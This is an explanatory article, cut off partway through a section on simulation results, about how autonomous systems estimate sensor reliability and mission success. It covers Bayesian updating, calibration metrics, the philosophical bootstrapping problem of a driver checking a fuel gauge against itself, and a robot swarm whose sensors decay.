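# How autonomous systems estimate the reliability of their own sensors and their chance of mission success

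## The two probabilities and how they are estimated

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for long stretches without a person directing it. Examples include warehouse robots, planetary landers, and software agents built on language models. These systems have no direct access to the world, so they must act on sensor readings, or on text from files and web pages, even though those inputs can be wrong. According to the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a sensor can be noisy, unreliable or broken, and even a good sensor can leave the situation ambiguous.

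An autonomous system needs to estimate two probabilities. Sensor reliability is the probability that a sensor's reading matches the true state of what it measures. Mission success probability is the probability, given what the system knows now, that it will reach a stated goal within limits such as a deadline or a fuel budget. Mission success usually depends on sensor reliability, which is often harder to estimate because a wrong reading can go unnoticed, while a failed mission tends to be obvious at the end.

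### A robot and a corridor

For example, a small robot might have ten minutes to carry a part across a warehouse. The short route runs through a corridor that pallets sometimes block. A detector reports either "clear" or "blocked", and the robot drives through the corridor if the report is "clear" and takes the long way round if it is "blocked".

The actual condition of the corridor is the state, and the detector's output is the reading. A sensor model, also called the likelihood, connects the two by giving the probability of each reading in each true state. The robot needs the reverse, the probability of each state given the reading it has just received. Bayes' rule does the reversal:

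$$P(s \mid z) = \frac{P(z \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(z \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Here $s$ is the state and $z$ is the reading. $P(s)$ is the prior, the probability of the state before the reading, and $P(s \mid z)$ is the posterior, the probability after it. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose pallets block the corridor on one trip in ten, and the detector is right 90% of the time whether the corridor is blocked or clear. If the detector reports "blocked", the posterior probability that the corridor is blocked is 0.9 × 0.1 divided by (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is one half. The corridor is clear nine times as often as it is blocked, so false alarms are as common as true ones.

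### Where the reliability figure comes from

The 90% in that calculation was an assumption. To estimate it from evidence, an engineer tests the detector 20 times on corridors whose condition she already knows, and it is right 18 times. The raw frequency is 0.90, but 20 trials are too few to fix the value precisely, so the robot should include that uncertainty in its later calculations.

The standard method treats the reliability $r$ as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and applies Bayes' rule. With no earlier information, every value of $r$ gets the same prior weight. The probability of a particular sequence of 18 right and 2 wrong readings is $r^{18}(1-r)^2$. Multiplying the flat prior by this and rescaling gives a beta distribution, here Beta(19, 3), with the number for right readings first. In general, the flat prior is Beta(1, 1), each observation adds one to the matching number, and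 the mean is the first number divided by the sum of both (Poole and Mackworth, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 10.1*). For the detector, the mean is 19/22, or 0.864.

This estimate is deliberately lower than the raw frequency of 0.90. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* justifies the correction using very small samples. With no tests, the formula gives one half, while the raw frequency is undefined. After one correct reading, the raw frequency is 100%, which would make an error impossible, while the beta mean is two thirds. More data narrows the curve. After 18 correct readings out of 20, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. After 180 out of 200, it would run from about 0.85 to 0.93.

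The recipe assumes that the trials are independent, that $r$ stayed the same throughout, and that the test corridors resemble those on the mission. It also combines false alarms and missed pallets into a single error rate. If the engineer tested only clear corridors, she has learned nothing about how often the detector misses a pallet. A proper sensor model would need separate counts for clear and blocked corridors.

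Above all, the example required someone to establish each corridor's condition through an independent check, meaning one that did not rely on the detector. Without that check, nobody could have counted the 18.

### From reliability to mission success

Suppose the robot delivers on time with probability 0.95 after a correct reading and 0.40 after a wrong one, when it either runs into pallets or wastes minutes on a needless detour. Before the reading comes in, the probability of success is

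$$P(\text{success}) = 0.95\,r + 0.40\,(1 - r) = 0.40 + 0.55\,r$$

With $r$ at its mean of 0.864, the estimated chance of mission success is about 0.875. Each percentage point of reliability adds a little over half a percentage point to that chance, so the detector's range of 0.70 to 0.97 gives a range of roughly 0.78 to 0.93 for the mission. If dust on the lens has cut the true reliability to 0.60, the true chance of success is 0.73, but the robot will keep computing 0.875 until something corrects its reliability estimate. The 0.95 and the 0.40 must also be estimated, presumably from past deliveries or a simulator.

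Plugging in the mean works here because the formula is linear in $r$, but it fails for longer chains. Suppose a mission needs ten correct readings in a row, with independent errors once $r$ is fixed. Raising the mean, 0.864, to the tenth power gives 0.23. Averaging $r^{10}$ over the whole Beta(19, 3) distribution gives 0.30, which a system can't calculate if it has stored only the mean. The second figure is higher because the detector may be very good, and a very good detector is much more likely to get all ten readings right.

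The estimate should also change when a reading arrives. In the earlier example, the corridor is blocked on one trip in ten. If the detector has its tested reliability of 86.4% whether the corridor is clear or blocked, a "clear" reading is right 98% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 94%. A "blocked" reading is right only 41% of the time, and the chance of success falls to 63% if the robot obeys it or 72% if it drives through anyway. A robot that always drove through would succeed 89.5% of the time, slightly more often than one that always followed its detector. To be useful for this decision, the detector would have to be more than 90% reliable, because assuming a clear corridor is already right 90% of the time.

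### Explicit and learned estimates

The corridor robot is an explicit Bayesian estimator that stores a probability for the unknown quantity and revises it by Bayes' rule. Two stored counts are enough to estimate the detector's reliability, but a moving robot needs to store more. The textbook chapter *Sequential Probability Models* describes one in a ring of 16 locations, four of which have doors. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.1 when there is not, and a command to step right moves it exactly one place 80% of the time. The estimator keeps a probability for each location. After each move it spreads these probabilities out according to the motion model, and after each reading it multiplies them by the sensor model and rescales them to sum to 1. If all locations start out equally likely and the sensor reports door, no door, door, with a command to step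 right between readings, the estimator assigns probability 0.42 to location 4 and 0.141 to the next most likely location. The 16 probabilities form a belief state, a summary of past observations that contains everything the system uses to predict and act.

The classical methods need models that someone must supply in advance. *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists three requirements: how the state changes, how states produce observations, and the statistics of the noise. When these are missing or wrong, the methods become much less practical.

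The alternative is to train a neural network on examples, without writing down a sensor model. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations change with each input. Those activations may come to carry information about a quantity nobody programmed the network to compute, which is called a learned representation. The network has no variable labelled "the reliability of the detector".

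This still requires known answers. *Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compared explicit filters with neural networks on five simulated systems. The filters received the equations and noise parameters. The networks received neither, but in the default setting they trained on 20,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, with the simulator's true state supplied at every step, which amounts to two million known answers. On a simulated quadrotor, the extended Kalman filter, an explicit method that treats the system as locally linear, had a median error of 0.287, against 5.70 for the best network. On tracking a target from bearings alone, without measuring its range, the best network narrowly beat the best filter, with an error of 168 against 181. The networks produced a single best guess at each step with no probability attached, so the comparison measured accuracy and not whether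 a network's confidence can be trusted.

Explicit estimators and neural networks are also inspected differently. An engineer can print an explicit estimator's probabilities, test its sensor model against fresh data, or change the prior and recompute. To inspect a network, researchers usually fit a probe, a small separate model trained to predict the quantity of interest from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned to compute that quantity. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on sequences for which the exact Bayesian belief could be calculated. In the easiest setting, a linear probe recovered that belief with an R² of 0.925, where 1 is perfect, but a probe on an untrained network of the same design did about as well. Even with random weights, a network's activations carry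 traces of recent inputs, and the probe could assemble the belief from those.

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small text-based maze, and found that task-relevant information was often easier to decode from the model than to see in its behaviour. In three illustrative failures, the model chose a blocked direction even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the direction was blocked. One stronger test is to change the network's activations and measure how much its output changes. X did this by swapping activations between sequences. In the easiest setting, swaps between different inferred states had a clearly larger effect than swaps within the same state, but in the hardest setting the difference almost vanished.

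An explicit estimator has the advantage here, though a legible number can still be a wrong one, as with the dusty lens.

### Scoring the estimates against outcomes

Probabilities from any method can be tested by collecting many of them and comparing them with what happened. This comparison can measure calibration and discrimination, and a system can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the missions given a 70% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures.

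Three measures are in common use. Write $p_i$ for the forecast on mission $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the mean squared error over $N$ missions, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins $B_k$, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast $\bar p_k$ and the success rate $\bar y_k$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

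$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_k - \bar p_k\bigr|$$

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies this formula to language-model agents. Chance-level ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In a hypothetical example, three forecasters each estimate the chance of success for the same ten missions, five of which succeed. The first gives every mission 50%. The second gives 80% to five missions, of which four succeed, and 20% to the other five, of which one succeeds. The third gives 95% to every mission that succeeds and 85% to every mission that fails.

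| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 95% or 85% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

(The ECE column uses ten equal bins.) The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which mission to call off. The 95%-or-85% forecaster separates successes from failures perfectly, but an operator who trusted its numbers would launch five missions that fail, each with a stated 85% chance of success. This fault is easier to fix, because an operator with a record of past outcomes can learn that "85%" from this forecaster means failure, whereas relabelling a constant forecast cannot produce a ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can raise all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC, and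 can push ECE towards zero just by predicting the overall success rate.

The Brier score responds to both faults. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the standard formula for the score as calibration loss minus resolution plus outcome uncertainty. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the different forecast groups depart from the overall rate. Outcome uncertainty is 0.25 for all three forecasters. The 80%-or-20% forecaster has no calibration loss and a resolution of 0.09, which gives a score of 0.16. The 95%-or-85% forecaster has the maximum resolution of 0.25 but a calibration loss of 0.36.

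ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a forecaster gives 10% to every success and 90% to every failure. With ten bins its ECE is 0.90, but with a single bin it is zero, because the average forecast and the success rate are both 50%. The Brier score has a different weakness, in that it penalizes extreme confidence only mildly. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), on robots that act from camera images and written instructions, contrasts it with the logarithmic score. When an attempt fails after a 99% forecast of success, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and after a 99.9% forecast it is just under 1. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and they grow without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

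All of these measures need a fair number of finished missions. If the corridor robot forecasts a 0.875 chance of success for each of 80 independent deliveries, and that forecast is exactly right, the number of successes will still usually be anywhere from about 64 to 76.

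## A driver who tests a fuel gauge by reading the fuel gauge

The engineer in the corridor example had an independent check on her detector, but a system in the field may have only the sensor's own readings. Since Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne in 2000, philosophers have argued about whether anyone can learn a sensor's reliability from its readings alone.

Roxanne's fuel gauge is in fact accurate, but she has no evidence for or against that. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, breaks her reasoning into five steps:

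1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So the reading matches the tank.
4. After many repetitions, the reading has matched the tank every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a driver who tests her fuel gauge by reading it for ten days. She believes each reading, such as "full" on the first day and "¼" on the second, and by the tenth evening she credits the gauge with a perfect record.

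Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and used the example to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. By that standard, Roxanne does nothing wrong. Her belief in step 1 is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief in step 2 is justified because the gauge is reliable, even though she doesn't know that it is. She reaches the remaining steps by deduction and induction. Vogel thought it obvious that she had learned nothing about her gauge, and concluded that reliabilism was false.

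The counting method from the corridor example fails in the same way. A robot that logged Roxanne's ten matches as ten correct readings would move from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(11, 1) and estimate the gauge's reliability at 11/12, or about 0.92. It would reach the same estimate for a gauge with a stuck needle.

### No independent check

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that some theories meet Cohen's requirement and still allow Roxanne's reasoning. A coherentist, who thinks beliefs are supported by how they fit together, can require her to know that the gauge is reliable but allow her to gain that knowledge at the same moment as her knowledge of the fuel level. She can then follow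 exactly the steps above. To rule them out, the theory has to require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she knows the fuel level.

A later paper, *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010), replaces the gauge with Cohen's own colour vision. Someone across the room holds up coloured cards. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his colour vision worked, and he does the same for the rest of the pack. Cohen says he has no independent check, because he infers each card's actual colour from how it looks. He also knows before the test starts that it will favour his eyesight, so passing it can't confirm that his colour vision is reliable.

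In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum turns that last point into a general ban on "no-lose investigations". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify believing the claim is false, and knows that it will justify believing the claim if the claim is true. In his example, a king has heard a rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to describe his conquests truthfully, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so they shouldn't lead him to believe the rumour, even if every story is true.

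But if Roxanne must know that the gauge is reliable before she trusts it, she needs a dipstick to check it, then a reason to trust the dipstick, and eventually she has no instruments left to check with. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, argues that there are only three ways out, none of them attractive. One can accept that bootstrapping gives knowledge, accept scepticism, or deny that people know the obvious consequences of what they know. On the third option, Roxanne could know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full" without knowing that the reading is correct.

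Reliabilists have looked for a less drastic repair. Briesen defends the reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, since it gives bad gauges the same favorable result as good ones. Vogel had objected that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types of process, some reliable and some not, so the choice of type looks arbitrary. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to solve that problem anyway. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a "no feedback" rule, under which an intermediate conclusion can support a further claim only if the original evidence supports that claim by itself. Cohen objects that this rule already stops Roxanne at step 3, which brings back the odd result about obvious consequences. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's ban is too broad and that fairly modest restrictions would be enough.

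Barnett asks whether self-assessment is special at all. Roxanne's mistake may just be that she trusts a questionable source, which she would be doing even if she never went on to think about the gauge. He argues for this by considering what would follow if her beliefs about the fuel were justified. A gauge that has five possible readings and points at random has about one chance in ten million of being right ten days in a row. Anyone justified in believing that the gauge was right on all ten days would therefore be justified in believing that it is reliable. Since Roxanne plainly isn't justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, Barnett concludes that she was never justified in believing that its readings were correct, and that she went wrong on day one at step 2.

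### The Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian estimator can leave aside what Roxanne knows. It needs a prior for the gauge and the probability of each reading if the gauge is reliable and if it isn't. (The prior has to come from somewhere, so the regress hasn't gone away, but the estimator can at least start work.)

Suppose the gauge has four marks: ¼, ½, ¾ and full. As far as Roxanne can tell, the tank is equally likely to be at any of them on any day. Titelbaum gets a similar effect by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel between readings, so that the readings show no pattern. A reliable gauge is right 95% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three marks. An unreliable gauge points to a mark at random. Roxanne's prior probability that the gauge is reliable is 0.5.

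The probability that a reliable gauge reads "full" is then

$$P(\text{full} \mid R) = 0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times \frac{0.05}{3} = 0.25$$

A random gauge also reads "full" with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule, written as odds, is

$$\frac{P(R \mid z)}{P(U \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid R)}{P(z \mid U)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(U)}$$

where $R$ is "reliable", $U$ is "unreliable" and $z$ is the reading. The first fraction on the right is 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Ten days of readings multiply the odds by 1 ten times, and Roxanne is still at 0.5.

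Before Roxanne looks at the gauge, the probability that its next reading will be correct is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, which is 0.60. Barnett calls this average the source's expected reliability, and argues that it is exactly how confident one should be in what the source reports when neither answer is favoured in advance. Roxanne should therefore have been 60% confident that the tank was full. Her mistake was to treat it as certain each day, and then to count that as evidence that the gauge was reliable.

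Now she buys a dipstick, which for simplicity is never wrong. A reliable gauge agrees with it with probability 0.95 and a random one with probability 0.25. If they agree, the posterior is

$$P(R \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.79$$

A second agreement on another day raises the probability that the gauge is reliable to about 0.94. If the first comparison had shown disagreement, the probability would have dropped to about 0.06, because a reliable gauge disagrees with the dipstick only 5% of the time and a random one 75% of the time. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, always equals the prior. Before the test, Roxanne expects agreement with probability 0.60 and disagreement with probability 0.40, and 0.60 × 0.79 plus 0.40 × 0.06 is about 0.5, her prior. A test that raised the probability whatever the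 outcome would break this equality, which is the Bayesian reason for Titelbaum's ban.

Titelbaum remarks that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes a check independent. In this calculation, a check helps only if an unreliable gauge would be less likely than a reliable one to agree with it. Even if the dipstick is right only 90% of the time, one agreement raises Roxanne's confidence in the gauge to about 0.77, provided the dipstick's errors are unrelated to the gauge's. A second dial wired to the same float in the tank is useless, however accurate the dial, because the two will agree whether or not the float works. Melchior raises a related worry about checking one thermometer with another, which is that both could be wrong even when they agree.

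Barnett shows that a source's statements about itself can provide some evidence. He imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If he tells her that some other islander is a knight, and her prior for that was also one half, she should now believe it with probability 3/4. If he tells her that he himself is a knight, the probability is 2/3. The self-report is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas he can be wrong about others in either direction. It still raises the probability above one half because a fool would deny being a knight half the time.

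That gain disappears if the islander might also be a knave, who always answers falsely, because a knave also always claims to be a knight. If Carol starts with equal probabilities for all three types, a "yes" makes knight and knave equally more likely, so the islander's expected reliability stays at one half. Similarly, an "OK" from a sensor's built-in self-test is evidence of reliability only if a broken sensor would sometimes fail to produce it.

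### Faults that leave a trace

The equal probabilities in Roxanne's case depended on her knowing nothing about how the fuel level changes. Most drivers know a good deal about this, so the readings can count against the gauge even without a dipstick to check the tank. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* similarly argues that a witness's bare claim to be reliable is worthless, but that a listener can use a rich body of testimony to judge the witness.

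Suppose Roxanne wants to know whether the needle is stuck. Her brother is away, nobody adds fuel, and she knows that her daily drive burns a quarter of a tank. A working gauge would show the same mark before and after a drive only if errors in one or both readings hid the drop. With the error rates above, and errors independent from day to day, that happens about 3% of the time, while a stuck needle always shows the same mark. If she starts with a 1% probability that the needle is stuck and 99% that the gauge works, one drive in which the needle doesn't move raises the probability that it is stuck to about 24%, and a second raises it to about 93%.

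Here, the driver's knowledge of fuel consumption serves as an independent check, though a less direct one than a dipstick. She could also detect a gauge that points at random, because it would rise when nobody had added fuel.

Other faults don't show up in ordinary readings. If the gauge always reads one mark too high, the needle still falls by a quarter after each drive. As long as Roxanne neither fills the tank to the top nor runs it dry, the readings match those of a good gauge on a fuller tank. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of the available data could distinguish two explanations. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to a good gauge, 0.25 to a random one and 0.25 to one that reads a mark too high. Enough sensible-looking readings will nearly rule out the random gauge and raise the probability of a good gauge to about 2/3. More such readings won't raise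 it further, but if the engine runs out of fuel with the needle on ¼, she will know that the gauge reads too high.

Cohen makes the same concession, with the same limit. If the colours of things had seemed unstable during his card test, he would have had reason to doubt his eyes, so the fact that nothing seemed odd is some evidence that they work. He thinks this evidence is far too weak to show that they are reliable, because nothing would have seemed odd even if his eyes always saw red things as green.

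Self-monitoring can therefore catch a fault that makes readings conflict with the system's model of the world, and each fault it rules out makes the sensor somewhat more credible. But it can't distinguish accurate readings from wrong ones that follow the same pattern, and any mistake in the model can mislead it. If Roxanne's brother has come home early and is topping up the tank every night, the motionless needle is correct and her 93% is a false alarm. These limits affect robots that estimate their own accuracy while they work, such as the swarm in the next section.

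### Whether the reading itself is certain

Roxanne has doubted whether the tank is full and whether the gauge is reliable, but so far she has not doubted that the gauge read "full". Bayesians usually treat evidence as certain in this way. Under strict conditioning, as *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes it, learning a piece of evidence sets its probability to 1 and leaves all the probabilities conditional on it unchanged.

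The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought people were seldom in a position to do this. Skyrms (2022), in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, describes his view, radical probabilism, as a form of fallibilism, the idea that any of one's beliefs could be mistaken. Jeffrey's rule lets the evidence stay uncertain. If an experience changes the probabilities of some exclusive possibilities $E_i$ that cover every case, the new probability of any hypothesis $H$ is

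$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

Suppose Roxanne glances at the dial at dusk and is 80% sure that it read "full" and 20% sure that it read "¾". If she still gives even odds that her gauge is reliable, the probability that the tank is full is 0.60 if the reading was "full" and about 0.13 if it was "¾". Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.51.

A strict conditioner can reach the same figure if she is certain only that she had a particular blurry impression of the dial, and treats her eyesight as one more noisy sensor with its own error rates. This approach is natural for an engineer because, whatever happened in the camera or the cable, the program that does the updating received some definite message and can take that message as given. Lower-level safeguards, such as running a calculation twice on separate hardware, can handle faults inside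 the computer itself.

However, there may be no clear stage at which to stop modeling errors. Each stage of processing can corrupt the signal, including those after the point where it is assumed to have arrived, and a system that models them all needs a probability for every way they could fail. Sometimes nobody has those numbers. Jeffrey's rule doesn't require them, but it provides no way to derive the 80%, and a system that can adopt any new probability loses much of the constraint that Bayes' rule was meant to impose. For most machines, the engineer's boundary seems the better default, provided the designer remembers that it is an assumption.

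The order of the evidence can also matter under Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a low-fuel lamp and a low needle each have probability 50%, and the two indicators agree 80% of the time. A glimpse of the lamp raises "lit" to 60%, which raises "needle low" to 56%. A glimpse of the needle then sets "needle low" to 60%, which raises "lit" to 62%. If the glimpses come in the other order, the needle ends at 62% and the lamp at 60%. This problem goes away if each glimpse supplies a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable that impression is if the lamp is lit than if it isn't. Ratios multiply, so their order makes no difference as long as the errors are independent. They also prevent double counting. A component that reports "80% likely to be full" may already have used the fact that the tank was full yesterday, and a system that combines that figure with its own memory of yesterday will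 use the fact twice.

Both rules assume that the experience does not change the conditional probabilities. This assumption fails if Roxanne sees at a glance both that the needle is on "full" and that it is bent against its stop, because she then also learns something about why it reads "full". Yablo develops a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule for such cases.

None of this helps Roxanne with her original project. If the gauge has a 0.5 probability of being reliable whether it reads "full" or "¾", and she is 80% confident that she saw "full" and 20% confident that she saw "¾", the probability that it is reliable is still 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

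## A robot swarm whose sensors decay

A robot in a swarm can compare its sensor readings with its neighbours', but this helps less if their sensors are getting worse too. Chin and Pinciroli (2025) studied such a swarm in *BayesCPF*. BayesCPF, the Bayes Collective Perception Filter, is a program that runs on every robot and estimates both a property of the world and the reliability of the sensor that measures it.

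The motivating example is a group of underwater robots surveying a coral reef for bleaching. Each robot uses an image classifier, which makes more mistakes as clouds dim the light. In the experiments, a floor of black and white tiles stands in for the reef. The robots wander over it at random, and a sensor under each robot reports the colour of the tile below. The robots aim to estimate $f$, the share of tiles that are black. Each sensor has an accuracy $b$, the probability that it reports the right colour, which is the same for black and white tiles. A sensor with $b = 1$ is perfect, and one with $b = 0.5$ is no better than a coin toss.

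### Two unknowns and one frequency

A robot reports black either because it is on a black tile and its sensor is right, or because it is on a white tile and its sensor is wrong. The probability of a black report is therefore

$$q = bf + (1-b)(1-f)$$

Suppose 80% of the tiles are black and the sensor is right 90% of the time. Then $q$ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If 90% of the tiles are black and the sensor is right 80% of the time, $q$ is again 0.74, because swapping $b$ and $f$ doesn't change the formula. A robot therefore can't tell the two situations apart by counting tiles, no matter how many it counts.

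There are many more such pairs. The formula can be rewritten as

$$(2b-1)(2f-1) = 2q-1$$

so the frequency of black reports fixes only the product on the left. A frequency of 0.74 also fits a perfect sensor on a floor that is 74% black, or an entirely black floor and a sensor that is right 74% of the time.

A robot that compares readings with a neighbour can tell which sensor is better, but not how accurate either one is. If one robot sees black 74% of the time and another sees it 68% of the time on the same floor, the first has the better sensor. But their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8 on a floor that is 80% black, or 0.8 and 0.725 on a floor that is 90% black.

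### How the filter works

BayesCPF takes its method for estimating $f$ from Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*. Each robot holds an assumed accuracy $\hat b$. If $n$ of its last $t$ observations were black, it solves the equation for the share of black tiles:

$$\hat x = \frac{n/t + \hat b - 1}{2\hat b - 1}$$

The robot limits the result to between 0 and 1. With 74% black reports and an assumed accuracy of 0.9, the local estimate is 0.8. The robot also computes a confidence in the estimate, which grows with the number of observations and with $(2\hat b - 1)^2$. For the same observations, a robot that assumes an accuracy of 0.9 has 16 times the confidence of one that assumes 0.6.

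The robots then broadcast their estimates and confidences to any neighbours in range, which was 0.7 metres in the experiments. Each robot averages its own estimate with those it receives, weighted by confidence, so a robot that overestimates its sensor's accuracy gets too much weight. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that the robots share. For example, if every sensor's accuracy has fallen to 0.8 but every robot still assumes 0.9, their estimates of the black fraction of a floor that is 80% black will all settle at about 0.725.

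Next, the robot needs a reference value for $f$ so that it can check its accuracy. It can't use its own latest local estimate, because that is the value of $f$ that makes the expected number of black reports equal to the actual number. The two would match whatever accuracy the robot had assumed. The neighbours' latest estimates are risky too. Chin and Pinciroli used them in an earlier method, and *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a feedback loop seen in preliminary experiments. Small chance differences led well-calibrated robots to adjust their assumed accuracies, which made their estimates worse and misled their neighbours, until the swarm settled on a wrong answer. The researchers added a statistical test so that a robot recalibrates only when it differs clearly from its neighbours. This helped a great deal in swarms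 where some robots had the wrong accuracy, but it had limits when all of them did.

BayesCPF instead uses a moving average of the robot's past combined estimates. It gives older estimates more weight because engineers calibrate robots before deployment, so early estimates should be more trustworthy. With three estimates, the oldest would count for half of the total. However, the window holds at most 1,000 estimates, so the reference changes during the mission. Once the earliest estimates leave the window, the initial calibration affects the reference only through later estimates, each computed with an accuracy that the robot inferred from earlier ones.

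With this reference, which I will write as $x'$, an extended Kalman filter updates the accuracy. It stores a mean and a variance for $b$. In the prediction step, it lowers the mean by the assumed rate of decay and increases the variance. In the update step, it compares the number of black reports with the number it expected, and moves the mean by

$$K\,(n - tq), \qquad K = \frac{\rho^2 H}{H^2\rho^2 + tq(1-q)}, \qquad H = t\,(2x'-1)$$

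where $\rho^2$ is the variance of the accuracy estimate and $q$ is computed from the predicted accuracy and $x'$. Suppose a robot assumes an accuracy of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its reference says that 80% of the tiles are black. It expects 296 black reports in 400 observations. If the sensor has really slipped to 0.8, it will get about 272, and the filter will lower the assumed accuracy to 0.877. Later updates will lower it further.

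The filter uses bell-shaped distributions, which extend below 0.5 and above 1, so a separate step keeps the accuracy estimate within those limits. If a distribution's mean falls outside them, the robot uses the mean of the part that lies inside, while the filter continues from the uncorrected mean.

Finally, the robot decides how many observations to keep. Old observations date from when the sensor was more accurate, so keeping them skews the estimates if accuracy is falling quickly, but discarding them makes the estimates noisier. The number BayesCPF keeps is inversely proportional to how fast $q$ is changing, up to a limit of 1,000. With the simulation settings, a robot that measured a decay of 0.00001 per time step would keep about 440 observations on a 95% black floor. On a 55% black floor, $q$ changes so slowly that the robot would keep the full 1,000.

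The filter's variance is probably too small, because the filter treats the reference as the true share of black tiles and successive updates reuse most of the same observations as though they were new. Chin and Pinciroli evaluated the estimates but not the variances, so their results don't show how far a robot could rely on the variances.

### What breaks the tie

The robot can't separate $b$ from $f$ using its readings alone, so the method relies on assumptions. The most important is that the robot is given its sensor's initial accuracy. If $b$ starts at 0.9 and the robot sees black 74% of the time, then $f$ must be 0.8. The method also assumes that the floor stays the same. If the frequency later falls to 68%, the robot can therefore attribute the change to its sensor, whose accuracy must have dropped to 0.8. If the floor could change, the readings would fit equally well with a stable sensor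 and a floor that had gone from 80% to 72.5% black. Assuming a fixed environment may be reasonable for coral over an afternoon, though probably not for air pollution. Chin and Pinciroli leave changing environments to future work.

The other assumption is the drift model, in which accuracy falls at a roughly constant average rate, with some random variation. In principle, knowing the rate exactly would be enough to determine $f$ without any calibration. A change in accuracy changes $q$ by $(2f-1)$ times as much, so if accuracy has fallen by 0.10 and $q$ by 0.06, $f$ must be 0.8. In practice nobody knows the rate that well, and BayesCPF uses it only to make a prediction, which it then corrects using the readings.

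They can't correct it much when about half the tiles are black. At $f = 0.5$, the formula gives $q = 0.5$ for every accuracy, since a sensor that misreads equal numbers of black and white tiles still reports half the tiles as black. At $f = 0.55$, $q$ ranges only from 0.50 for a useless sensor to 0.55 for a perfect one. A robot would then need about 2,500 observations to distinguish a perfect sensor from one that is right 80% of the time by a margin of two standard errors, compared with about two dozen at $f = 0.95$. In the Kalman filter example above, a reference of 0.55 instead of 0.8 would have lowered the assumed accuracy only from 0.9 to 0.8994.

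### Results while the sensors decay

The simulations used 15 robots and ran for 60,000 0.1-second time steps, or 100 minutes. Chin and Pinciroli ran 30 trials of each configuration, on floors that were 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% black. The sensors' true accuracy began at 1.0 or 0.8 and fell by an average of 0.00001 per step. The robots assumed a starting accuracy of 1.0 or 0.8, which was sometimes wrong, and a decay rate of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the true rate.

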